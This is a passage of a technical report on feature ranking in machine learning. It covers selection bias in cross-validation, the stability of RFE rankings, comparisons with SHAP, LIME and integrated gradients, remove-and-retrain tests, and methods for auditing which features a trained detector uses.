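On Madelon, the biased procedure gave accuracy estimates above 90 per cent for classifiers that did no better than chance. On the colon data, the classifiers were less accurate than labelling every test sample cancerous, which would have been correct for 30 of the 42 samples. Across the two-class datasets, the biased procedure overstated accuracy by 9 to 43 percentage points. On datasets with ten or more classes, which had at least 100 training examples under this design, its estimates were never more than five points too high.

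### Why tuning needs a second loop

The correct procedure still overstated accuracy on the colon data by 11 points. Kuncheva and Rodríguez tried many numbers of features, chose the one with the highest cross-validated accuracy, and reported that accuracy. With a filter that sets the number of features itself, the overstatement was only 3 points.

Varma and Simon isolated this second bias in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (2006). They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features, so every classifier had a true error of 50 per cent. They correctly repeated the feature selection inside every fold, but they also tried many settings of the classifier and kept the lowest error. That error averaged 41.7 per cent for an SVM and 37.8 per cent for shrunken centroids, a method whose setting controls how many features it uses.

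Trying more settings makes the bias more likely. Suppose $K$ settings all have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest one falls below the true error is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K,$$

which is 99.9 per cent for ten settings. Estimates from the same data aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but choosing the minimum still favours lucky estimates.

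Nested cross-validation chooses how many features RFE keeps without using the test examples. The outer loop sets a fold aside for testing. The inner loop runs cross-validated RFE on the remaining examples to rank the features and choose how many to keep. The resulting classifier is then tested on the outer fold.

Nested cross-validation with ten folds in each loop runs the full elimination 110 times, plus 11 more to produce the final list. Removing 2,000 genes one at a time therefore takes 242,000 training runs. Halving the gene set at each step reduces the total to about 1,450.

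Varma and Simon's nested estimate of the error was 35.3 per cent on data with a real signal, where the true error was 32.0 per cent, and 54.2 per cent on random data, where it was 50 per cent. They attribute both gaps to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but this can't explain the gap on random data, because a classifier trained on random data is wrong half the time however many samples it has. A likelier cause is that removing one sample from two classes of 20 puts that sample's class in the minority, which pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer.

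### Equally accurate classifiers with different features

Repeating the elimination in every fold also shows how much the list of selected features depends on which examples are used. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that with thousands of genes, the list from one fold will generally share only a few genes with the list from the full data. The error can still be very similar across folds, because many sets of features predict the label about equally well, especially when features are correlated.

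Different methods can also select different features from the same data. In *Iterative feature perturbation method as a gene selector for microarray data*, Canul-Reich, Hall and colleagues compared SVM-RFE with their own method, which adds noise to each feature in turn and removes the features whose disturbance changes the accuracy least. On the colon data, both methods reached about 82 per cent accuracy with 70 to 200 genes, but they shared only about 60 per cent of those genes. This overlap may overstate the agreement between independent methods, because the new method breaks ties with SVM weights, which RFE also uses.

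Canul-Reich and her co-authors also ranked genes with a t test, a filter that compares each gene's average in the two classes. The t test shared only 15 to 20 per cent of its selected genes with either elimination method, yet it gave the most accurate classifiers at nearly every subset size. On lung cancer data, the t test and the noise method had as little as 6.6 per cent of their genes in common, while both reached about 57 per cent accuracy. This second comparison is weaker evidence because guessing would score 50 per cent on their measure, so both lists may consist mostly of uninformative genes.

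### Measuring agreement between rankings

Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2020) distinguish measures that compare complete rankings from measures that compare selected subsets. For complete rankings of $p$ features, the usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$ and there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2 - 1)}.$$

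Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. It gives every position equal weight, which can hide disagreement at the top. For example, if two rankings of 50 features are identical except that each of the top ten features has swapped places with the feature ten places below it, the correlation is still 0.90, although the two top-ten lists have no features in common.

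An analyst who plans to use only the top $k$ features can count how many the two lists share. But a raw count rises with $k$ even for random lists. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this. Each of the $k$ features in one list has a chance of $k/p$ of appearing in a random second list, so two random lists share $k^2/p$ features on average. If the actual lists share $r$, the index is

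$$\frac{r - k^2/p}{k - k^2/p}.$$

The numerator is the overlap beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest value the numerator could have. With $p = 50$, $k = 10$ and $r = 6$, two random lists would share two features on average, so the index is $(6 - 2)/(10 - 2) = 0.5$. The index is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for random ones. For more than two lists, Kuncheva averages the index over all pairs.

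The correction matters little for short lists from a large pool. If two methods each choose 100 of 2,000 genes and share 60, chance accounts for only five, and the index is 0.58. The correction matters much more in another experiment by Canul-Reich and colleagues, which kept only the 200 colon genes with the best t-test scores before running the elimination methods. With 97 genes, all three methods reached about 86 per cent accuracy, and the t-test list shared just under half its genes with each of the other two. Two random lists of 97 from those 200 would share 48.5 per cent on average, so the index is below 0.03, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

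Kuncheva tested the index on Spambase by running forward selection ten times with different random splits of the data. When she averaged 100 splits to score each candidate, every run chose the frequency of the dollar sign first, but agreement dropped at the second feature. Agreement was lower overall when she averaged only ten splits. The runs also agreed fairly well on which features to add last, including the words "you", "your" and "receive".

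Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 published measures of stability. They warn that researchers may be drawn to whichever one favours their own method. One of these measures, Kuncheva's index, requires feature lists of equal length, which is a problem when cross-validation yields a different number of features each time.

Their own approach starts from how often each feature is selected. If a share $\hat{p}_f$ of $M$ lists contains feature $f$, the variance of its selection is

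$$s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat{p}_f(1 - \hat{p}_f).$$

This is zero for a feature that is always or never selected, and largest for one selected half the time. Nogueira and colleagues prove that the average overlap between pairs of lists is the average list length minus the sum of these variances. For lists of equal length, Kuncheva's index can therefore be written as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_f s_f^2}{k(1 - k/p)}.$$

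In the example with 50 features, eight appear in only one of the two lists. Each has a variance of 0.5, which again gives $1 - 4/8 = 0.5$. Nogueira and colleagues' measure extends this to lists of varying length and provides confidence intervals, so an analyst can test whether one method is more stable than another.

### Averaging over resamples

An analyst can make a ranking steadier by repeating the work on many random samples of the data and combining the results. There are several ways to do this with RFE:

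- Multiple SVM-RFE, from Duan, Rajapakse and colleagues (2005), in *Multiple SVM-RFE for gene selection in cancer classification with expression data*, combines results inside the elimination loop. At each step, it trains several linear SVMs on subsamples and scores each feature from all their weights. A few unusual examples are then less likely to cause a removal.
- Rank averaging runs a complete elimination on each sample and then averages each feature's rank.
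- Stability selection also runs a complete elimination on each sample, but scores a feature by the share of runs that place it in the top $k$.

Rank averaging and stability selection can order features differently. Suppose one feature ranks first in half the runs and 60th in the others, while a second always ranks 20th. Averaging ranks the second feature higher, since its mean rank is 20 and the first feature's is 30.5. Stability selection with $k = 10$ ranks the first feature higher, because it reaches the top ten in half the runs and the second never does.

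Averaging ranks across runs can also hide how predictive correlated features are. In the earlier example, one twin ranked first and the other sixth, with four independent features between them. If each twin ranks first in half the runs and sixth in the rest, its average rank is 3.5. The independent features also average 3.5, so all six tie, even though either twin alone predicts the outcome better than any independent feature.

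Abeel, Helleputte and colleagues tested rank averaging on four cancer datasets in *Robust biomarker identification for cancer diagnosis with ensemble feature selection methods*. They drew 500 subsamples, each with 90 per cent of the data, and ran RFE on bootstrap samples from each subsample. Compared with a single run of RFE, combining the rankings increased stability, measured with Kuncheva's index, by up to almost 30 per cent and improved classification by about 15 per cent. The gain in stability was clearest for lists of a few tens of genes.

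However, two subsamples of this size share about 90 per cent of their examples. Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, repeated the comparison on four breast cancer datasets. Combining rankings also made SVM-RFE more stable when the samples overlapped, but not when the samples had no patients in common or came from different datasets. It did not significantly improve accuracy.

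The same study found that 100 genes chosen at random predicted relapse about as well as any selected list. No selection method was significantly better, although the gap between selected and random lists widened for shorter lists. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a particular choice of genes unless random lists of the same length do worse.

### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

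Abeel and colleagues measure stability and accuracy together because, as they note, a method that always returned the same features, whatever the data, would be perfectly stable and probably useless.

A less obvious failure is that resampling a single dataset can make a chance correlation look stable. In the experiment with shuffled diagnoses, an unrelated gene might by chance have a correlation of 0.43 with the label across all 62 samples. In subsamples of 90 per cent, that correlation would typically change by only about 0.03. The gene would keep ranking high, which the analyst could mistake for evidence of a real effect. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how much stability chance alone can produce.

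A method can also be stable because it repeats the same mistake on every sample. The t test was the most stable of the three methods that Canul-Reich and colleagues compared, but like any filter that scores features separately, it would always miss a pair of features that predict the class only through their exclusive-or.

Resampling can't reveal a quirk that runs through the whole dataset either, such as the link between "george" and legitimate mail in Spambase.

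## How elimination rankings compare with attribution methods

RFE ranks features by training many classifiers on labelled data. Attribution methods instead divide a finished model's output or accuracy among its inputs. Someone who wants to know why a finished spam filter blocked a particular email usually uses an attribution method. Common ones are Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients.

### Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients

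Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the analyst chooses a function $v(S)$ that gives the payoff of any subset $S$. With $n$ features in the full set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

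The difference in brackets is what $j$ adds when it joins $S$. The fraction in front turns the sum into an average over every order in which the features could join. The values of all the features add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

SHAP applies this formula to a single prediction. It takes a trained model, the example to explain, and a set of background examples. The payoff of a subset is the model's average output when the features in the subset keep the example's values and the others take values from the background examples. SHAP returns one signed number per feature, and these numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the example and its average output over the background examples. Going through every subset is usually impractical, so SHAP approximates the values, as *RankingSHAP* (2024) explains.

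A spam filter might output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise. Its average output over all emails is 0.5. For an email with the first switch on and the second off, fixing either switch at its value in that email leaves the average at 0.5, and fixing both raises it to 1. Each switch therefore adds 0 if it is fixed first and 0.5 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25.

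LIME also takes in a trained model and one example. It makes many altered copies of the example, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution, and they depend on how LIME weights the copies. The two-switch example has four possible copies. If each flipped switch halves a copy's weight, both switches get a coefficient of one third. If all four copies have equal weight, both get zero, as they would from any linear classifier.

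Integrated gradients needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, such as a neural network. It takes in the example $x$ and a baseline $x^0$ that stands for "no information", often a black image. It then moves from the baseline to the example in $k$ equal steps, averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and multiplies by the feature's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x_j^0)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + \tfrac{m}{k}(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_j}.$$

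With enough steps, the results add up to the difference between the output at the example and the output at the baseline.

This sum can hide features that matter. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that outputs $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are always equal, so every slope is zero and both features get zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Shapley values with the same baseline are also zero, because changing a feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if it is changed first and lowers it by 1 if it is changed second, and the two effects average to zero. The zeros are correct shares of a total of zero, but they don't mean that the model ignores these features.

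### Four differences from RFE

| | RFE | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | A new classifier after every removal | One finished model | One finished model | One finished model |
| Scope | Whole dataset | One example | One example | One example |
| Absent feature | Deleted before retraining | Values from other examples | Altered values | Baseline value |
| Main cost | $p$ training runs | Up to $2^p$ subsets, or a sample | Many model outputs and a small regression | $k$ slope calculations |

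An explanation of one example can differ greatly from a summary of the dataset. In the earlier suppressor example, the filter had weights of 0.9375 for links, −0.5625 for length and 0.3 for exclamation marks. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average. An email one standard deviation above average in links, two above average in length and average in exclamation marks gets SHAP values of 0.9375 for links, −1.125 for length and 0 for exclamation marks. Its length keeps it out of the spam folder. In an unusually short email, length would count towards spam. RFE's ranking places length second but can't show either effect. Analysts who want a global ranking from SHAP usually average the absolute values over many examples, because the signed values cancel out.

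Whether a method's scores are meaningful depends partly on how it simulates a missing feature. SHAP, like permutation importance, can combine feature values that never occur together. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when the inputs are actually changed, and the model must have been trained on, or explicitly regularised for, the kind of altered input that defines the scores. By that standard, filling in values that the model was not trained on is invalid. RFE avoids this problem by retraining the classifier after removing features, but the analyst may want to explain the original classifier. Training a model with randomly missing inputs from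 the start would avoid both problems.

RFE can also handle datasets with more features than exact Shapley values can. For the 57 features of Spambase, RFE needs 57 training runs, while exact Shapley values involve $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ subsets. Sampling makes it practical to estimate Shapley values. Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020), in *Interpretable feature subset selection*, compared sampled values with exact ones on datasets with fewer than ten features, and found errors of 0.5 to 10 per cent with 100 samples and at most 4 per cent with 1,000.

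RFE is impractical for images. Removing the pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph one at a time would mean training 50,176 networks, while integrated gradients with $k = 25$ needs 25 gradient calculations per image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) reject RFE for images on these grounds in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ranking of pixel positions would also be hard to interpret, since the same position can show a wing in one photograph and sky in another.

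### The twins under each method

The twin data from the section on correlated features has a pair of twin features correlated at 0.9 and four independent features. The full least-squares model gives each twin a weight of 0.368 and each independent feature a weight of 0.6.

The SHAP values below are for an example that is one standard deviation above average on every feature, and are computed by replacing each absent value independently of the others. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers if the baseline is the average example, and so does LIME if it varies the features independently.

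| Method | Each twin | Each independent feature |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.368 | 0.6 |
| Refit cost | 0.026 | 0.36 |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 0.258 | 0.36 |
| RFE rank | 1 and 6 | 2 to 5 |

SHAP values are useful for examining this model's score for this example. If one twin's value were average and nothing else changed, the score would drop by 0.368. That number doesn't measure how well the twin could predict the outcome in another model.

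Refit cost helps someone decide whether to stop collecting one particular feature, but a twin's low score is no reason to drop both.

The Shapley share differs from SHAP in its payoff $v(S)$, which is the variance that a model explains after training on only the features in $S$. A twin adds 0.49 if it joins before the other and 0.026 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.258. The Shapley share suits someone who wants to divide the credit for a model's accuracy without double counting. The six shares add up to 1.956 of the outcome's total variance of 2, and the twins' joint share of 0.516 exceeds that of any independent feature.

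RFE's order suits someone choosing a small set of features. This order comes from retraining, not from the choice of score. If an analyst ranked these six features by average absolute SHAP value and retrained after each removal, one twin would still be removed first, the other's weight would rise to 0.7, and the final order would be the same.

### Weights and the location of the signal

A low score for a twin understates how much signal it contains, while a high score for a suppressor overstates it. Haufe and colleagues explain why suppressors score high in their work on brain recordings. A linear classifier's weights describe how to extract a signal from the measurements, including which shared noise to subtract, but not where the signal lies. RFE's squared weight has the same limitation, as do SHAP and integrated gradients, which for a linear model multiply the weight by the feature's value.

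Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights $w$ into a pattern. For a classifier with one output, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between a feature and the classifier's output.

Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2018), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, describe a closely related score, FIRM, which they first presented in 2009. It has two steps. For every value $t$ of feature $j$, compute the average score that the classifier gives to examples with that value:

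$$q_j(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(X) \mid X_j = t\big].$$

The importance of the feature is the standard deviation of $q_j$ over the data. If the average score is the same whatever the feature's value, the importance is zero. For a linear classifier and normally distributed features, FIRM equals

$$Q_j = \frac{(\Sigma w)_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation and the sign shows the direction of the effect. Changing a feature's units therefore leaves its importance unchanged.

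In the twin data, FIRM gives each twin $0.368 + 0.9 \times 0.368 = 0.7$ and each independent feature 0.6, so both twins rank first. In the suppressor example, it gives links 0.6, exclamation marks 0.3 and length 0. These numbers match the features' correlations with the label because, as Zien and colleagues show, FIRM for a least-squares classifier with unlimited data depends only on the covariance between each feature and the label. Ranking such a classifier's features by FIRM is therefore the same as ranking them with a correlation filter.

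FIRM can therefore assign high importance to a feature that the classifier never uses. In the first spam filter, "650" had a weight of zero but occurred in the same emails as "george", so FIRM gives both words the same importance. This is correct as a measure of how much a word tells us about the score an email will get, but wrong as a measure of whether deleting the word would change that score.

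The same property can also reveal patterns that are hard to see in the weights. Zien and colleagues planted the sequence GATTACA in 2,500 random strings of DNA, replaced one letter in each copy with a random one, and trained an SVM to distinguish these strings from 2,500 others. Most copies contained an error, so the SVM relied on shorter fragments, and its weights for the complete sequence were erratic. FIRM takes into account that the fragments occur together, and it clearly identified GATTACA as the most important sequence in the region where they had planted it. FIRM requires no retraining, but it needs the distribution of the features, which analysts usually have to approximate.

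### Remove and retrain

Attribution methods disagree about which pixels a neural network uses, and nobody knows the right answer in advance. A common test deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. But a network trained on whole photographs does badly on damaged ones, whichever pixels are missing. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A network retrained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar input.

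They therefore proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and apply the attribution method to every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour of the dataset.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels replaced.

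Like RFE, ROAR removes inputs and retrains the model, but it tests rankings from other methods and removes the most important inputs first. A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better attribution method. ROAR also removes different pixels from different images and never updates the ranking after retraining.

Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative, to show the effect of retraining. They removed the features in the worst possible order, all the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

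The main experiment covered 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and two smaller collections, one of birds and one of food. It also included the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels and replaces the rest. This produced 540 altered datasets, with five networks for each.

Integrated gradients, plain gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of plain gradients) all did worse than a random ranking, at every percentage and on all three collections. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random, but Hooker and colleagues could not explain why.

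*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When pixels were removed according to rankings from integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy after retraining didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Several other methods passed the test.

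### Does ROAR test the model or the data?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one the attribution method explained. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a ranking, because the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information. To tell these cases apart, they suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once the last duplicate is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) states the objection more directly, arguing that a test based on a series of retrained models mostly shows whether an attribution method finds the key features of the dataset.

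An attribution method that ranked "george" first, "remove" second and "650" last would describe the first spam filter correctly, but it would fail ROAR. If ROAR deleted "george" and retrained the filter, the new filter would switch to "650" and lose no accuracy. The ranking would pass the reverse test, because keeping "george" and "remove" preserves the filter's full accuracy.

Cai and colleagues identify another cause of misleading results, which they call the sign issue. Attributions can be negative, and ROAR removes the most positive pixels first. Suppose wheels are strong evidence for "car" and weaker evidence for "aeroplane". ROAR removes the wheels from photographs of cars, where they get positive scores, but leaves them in photographs of aeroplanes, where they count against "aeroplane" and get negative scores. Wheels then appear only on aeroplanes, so the removal has made them more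 informative, and the retrained network can use them to identify an aeroplane with certainty.

SmoothGrad-Squared may succeed partly because squaring removes the sign of each attribution. But when Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions without averaging over noisy copies of the input, the results were only slightly better than random, so removing the sign can't be the whole explanation.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels and fine-tuning the original network instead of training a new one. In the version that needs the least compute, they adjust only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label. Because the other layers don't change, the network has less opportunity to learn to use information it previously ignored. With a tenth of the training examples and a tenth as many passes through them, this is about 100 times faster than full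 retraining.

Cai and colleagues compared the tests on three small image datasets with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and plain gradients all did worse than random again, and integrated gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. When they kept the top pixels instead, integrated gradients always came first, whether they retrained or fine-tuned the model. They take this as support for their tests because there are theoretical reasons to prefer integrated gradients. The argument is partly circular, since the tests are meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, and found that it barely distinguished between methods.

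Results from the new tests can still contradict the theory. On SwinT, a network with a different design from ResNet-50, Cai and colleagues found that integrated gradients did no better than random. They suggest that the slopes may be close to zero along most of the path from the baseline, or that interacting features may cancel out, as in the example of $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. Adding noise to the points along the path restored good results.

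Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD (remove and debias) in 2022 as another response to ROAR. When missing pixels are filled with an average colour, the filled patches are visible and their outline can reveal the object. ROAD instead estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours, adds some noise, and doesn't retrain the model. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of image models for vehicles, uses ROAD rather than ROAR because ROAD avoids both unfamiliar inputs and the computation needed to retrain.

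Recent assessments of these tests conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists retraining among the measures of how faithfully an explanation describes a model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) is more critical, reporting that an attribution method can do well under ROAR when the most important pixels are removed first and badly when the least important are removed first, and that ROAD's results vary with the model, the dataset and the length of training. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026) finds that both tests are biased towards blurry attributions. Similarly, in the CIFAR-10 study, smoothing one method's attributions was enough to bring it level with the two best.

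A good ROAR result is therefore reasonable evidence that a ranking finds information in the data. But if the ranking is meant to show which inputs one network uses, a bad result is only weak evidence against it, especially for images, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

### Testing rankings against known answers

Researchers who generate their own data know which features are relevant, so they can check a ranking directly. Overschie (2021), in *A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms*, built open-source software for such comparisons. He points out that studies usually judge a ranking by training a classifier on its top features, but they use different classifiers, so their results aren't comparable.

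*Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* combines artificial data with a test that also works when the correct ranking is unknown. The test plots the accuracy of classifiers trained on the top feature, the top two, the top three and so on, much like RFE's elimination curve. A second curve does the same starting from the bottom of the ranking. With a good ranking, the first curve rises quickly and the second stays low for as long as possible. Random rankings provide the baseline.

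The hardest artificial dataset had 1,000 examples and 100 features, 27 of them relevant. Nine of these were related to the label individually, and the other 18 only through exclusive-or pairs. ReliefF and random forests placed the most relevant features near the top. SVM-RFE and information gain, a filter that scores features separately, spread them through the ranking. SVM-RFE probably did this because its linear classifier can't use exclusive-or pairs, so the result doesn't show that elimination itself failed.

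The choice of classifier for the curves also matters. The curves for good and bad rankings looked the same with naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent, but differed with quadratic-kernel SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

On 35 real datasets, no ranking method was always best. On one gene dataset, with 72 samples and 12,533 genes, SVM-RFE put more relevant genes at the top than ReliefF did, but also left more of them at the bottom. The twin data suggests how this can happen. RFE's top four features explain 1.57 of the variance, compared with 1.44 for the static ranking's top four, so RFE does better on the first curve. But the lowest two of the six relevant features explain 0.85 under RFE and only 0.516 under the static ranking, so the static ranking looks better on the second curve. This is because RFE's lowest two are a twin and an independent feature, while the static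 ranking's are both twins. A low second curve matters to someone who wants to find every relevant gene, but much less to someone building a small classifier.

Knowing which features are relevant in the data allows a fair test of RFE, but the same test could mark an attribution method wrong for correctly reporting that the classifier ignores one of those features. A fair test of attribution needs a model whose workings are known, such as a linear formula.

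### Attribution and selection in search engines

Learning-to-rank, the branch of machine learning that orders search results, uses both attribution and feature selection. Its models score each document from features such as word matches and page length, then sort the documents by score, so an explanation may have to cover the order of a whole list. *RankSHAP* (2024) describes several adaptations of attribution methods. One applies LIME to each of the top documents and adds up the results. *Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) instead fits LIME's linear model to the order of the list. RankingSHAP computes Shapley values from how much the order changes when the model loses a feature.

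*RankingSHAP* argues that selection methods can't show which of the chosen features matter most. That applies to methods that return only a subset. RFE ranks the features, but it doesn't show how much more important one feature is than the next.

Lyu, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?*, tested seven methods that select features during training. They did not test RFE, SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients, but their results are relevant to the difference between explaining single cases and ranking features for a whole dataset. Local methods choose different features for each document, while global methods choose one set for all documents.

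TabNet, a local method, did best at first. On Yahoo search data with 699 features, it used about six features per document and scored 77.7 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 76.9 for an ordinary neural network using all the features. TabNet has its own network design, so selection may not account for the whole difference. The advantage disappeared when Lyu and colleagues limited which features were available. A local method needs every feature as input before it can choose among them, so it doesn't reduce the cost of collecting them. The global methods were less affected, and the best of them cut the cost of retrieving features by more than 70 per cent while keeping 96 per cent of the performance. RFE is also global, so its rankings are suited to reducing retrieval costs too.

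### Shapley values as a selection method

Tripathi and colleagues compared Shapley values with RFE directly, but the values they used involve retraining. Their payoff for a subset is the reduction in training error when a linear classifier trains on those features alone. They then divide the full classifier's remaining error among the features:

$$e_j = \frac{c}{n} - \phi_j,$$

where $c$ is the error without any features. A feature with a negative $e_j$ reduces the error by more than an equal share of $c$, and the method selects it.

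On a heart disease dataset, this rule selected three of 13 features. A linear SVM was 81 per cent accurate with those three and 84 per cent accurate with all 13. On a diabetes dataset, the rule selected only blood sugar, and accuracy was 75 per cent with that feature alone, compared with 77 per cent with all features. On two larger datasets, no feature had a negative value, so the rule selected none.

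Tripathi and colleagues also used the values as a ranking and compared it with cross-validated RFE and ReliefF. They say their method does better in most cases, but in most of their significance tests the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level. In the rest, their method did significantly better. They recommend it only for linear classifiers. With non-linear kernels, the selected features changed from trial to trial and sometimes included none of those selected with a linear classifier.

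The twin data shows a weakness in the selection rule. With squared error and only the six relevant features, the threshold $c/n$ is 2/6, or 0.333. Each twin's Shapley share is 0.258, so the rule rejects both and keeps the four independent features, which leaves an error of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for RFE's top four. Adding two irrelevant features lowers $c/n$ to 0.25, and the rule then selects both twins, although the twins themselves have not changed.

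## Auditing what a detector uses

An auditor usually receives a detector that someone else has trained. Running RFE on the original training labels would produce a series of new classifiers, none of which is the detector under audit. The first spam filter in this report used "george" and ignored "650", which occurs in the same emails. If retraining split the weight between the two words, each would score below "remove", and RFE would drop one of them at random. If it dropped "george", RFE would rank "650" first, "remove" second and "george" last, even though the filter ignores "650" and uses "george" most.

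Such a ranking still shows which features a detector trained on this data could come to rely on, which is useful to know before building one. An audit of a finished detector needs a ranking based on that detector's own outputs or on a close copy of it. An auditor can get this ranking by masking features in the detector, fitting a surrogate to its outputs, or repeating its training recipe.

### Masking features without retraining

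Masking replaces a feature's values with uninformative ones, such as the feature's average or values from other examples, and leaves the detector unchanged. Elimination by masking has four steps:

1. Record the detector's output for every audit example.
2. Mask each remaining feature in turn, together with all the features already eliminated, and measure how much the outputs change.
3. Eliminate the feature whose masking changes the outputs least.
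4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature is masked.

With $p$ features, this takes $p(p+1)/2$ passes over the audit examples but no training. In the spam filter, with averages as the replacement values, the procedure correctly eliminates "650" first (no change), then "remove" (a mean squared change of 0.16), and keeps "george" until the end. Measuring the change in outputs is safer than measuring the change in error, because a feature can alter many decisions and leave the error the same if it corrects as many as it spoils.

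Recursive elimination is useful even without retraining. Suppose a filter passes any email that contains "george" or "650", and the two words always appear together. Masking either word alone changes nothing, so scoring features one at a time gives both a score of zero. Once elimination has permanently masked one word, masking the other changes the result for every email that contained the pair.

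Masking misleads when the detector was not trained on inputs like the masked ones, as with the damaged photographs in the ROAR experiments. An auditor should therefore repeat the elimination with different replacement values. If the ranking of inputs changes, it partly reflects how the detector handles unfamiliar inputs.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem by deleting steps from the written reasoning of five language models on mathematics problems, without retraining the models. They kept a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and still assigned the shortened text a reasonably high probability. Deleting steps in an order based on the model's gradients left 18 to 31 per cent of the steps, depending on the model and the problem set. A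 random order left 22 to 33 per cent, and an order chosen by another language model left 31 to 43 per cent. The gradient-based order left the fewest steps in nine of ten comparisons, but usually only a few percentage points fewer than the random order. A greedy search can therefore find a small sufficient set without a good ranking.

### Fitting a surrogate

A surrogate is a second model trained to reproduce the detector's outputs instead of the true labels. The auditor runs the detector on a large set of examples, records its scores, and runs RFE on the surrogate with those scores as the target. The auditor doesn't need access to the detector's internals or the original labels.

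The auditor must report, for each number of features, how closely the surrogate agrees with the detector on held-out examples. Overall agreement can be misleading when alarms are rare. If a malware scanner flags 1 per cent of files, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 99 per cent of the time. Reporting agreement separately for flagged and unflagged files would show that the surrogate misses every file the scanner flags.

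Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same features. A surrogate that relies on "650" reproduces every score of the spam filter, which relies on "george". The auditor can't distinguish the two using ordinary emails, but can write test emails that contain only one of the words and submit them to the real filter.

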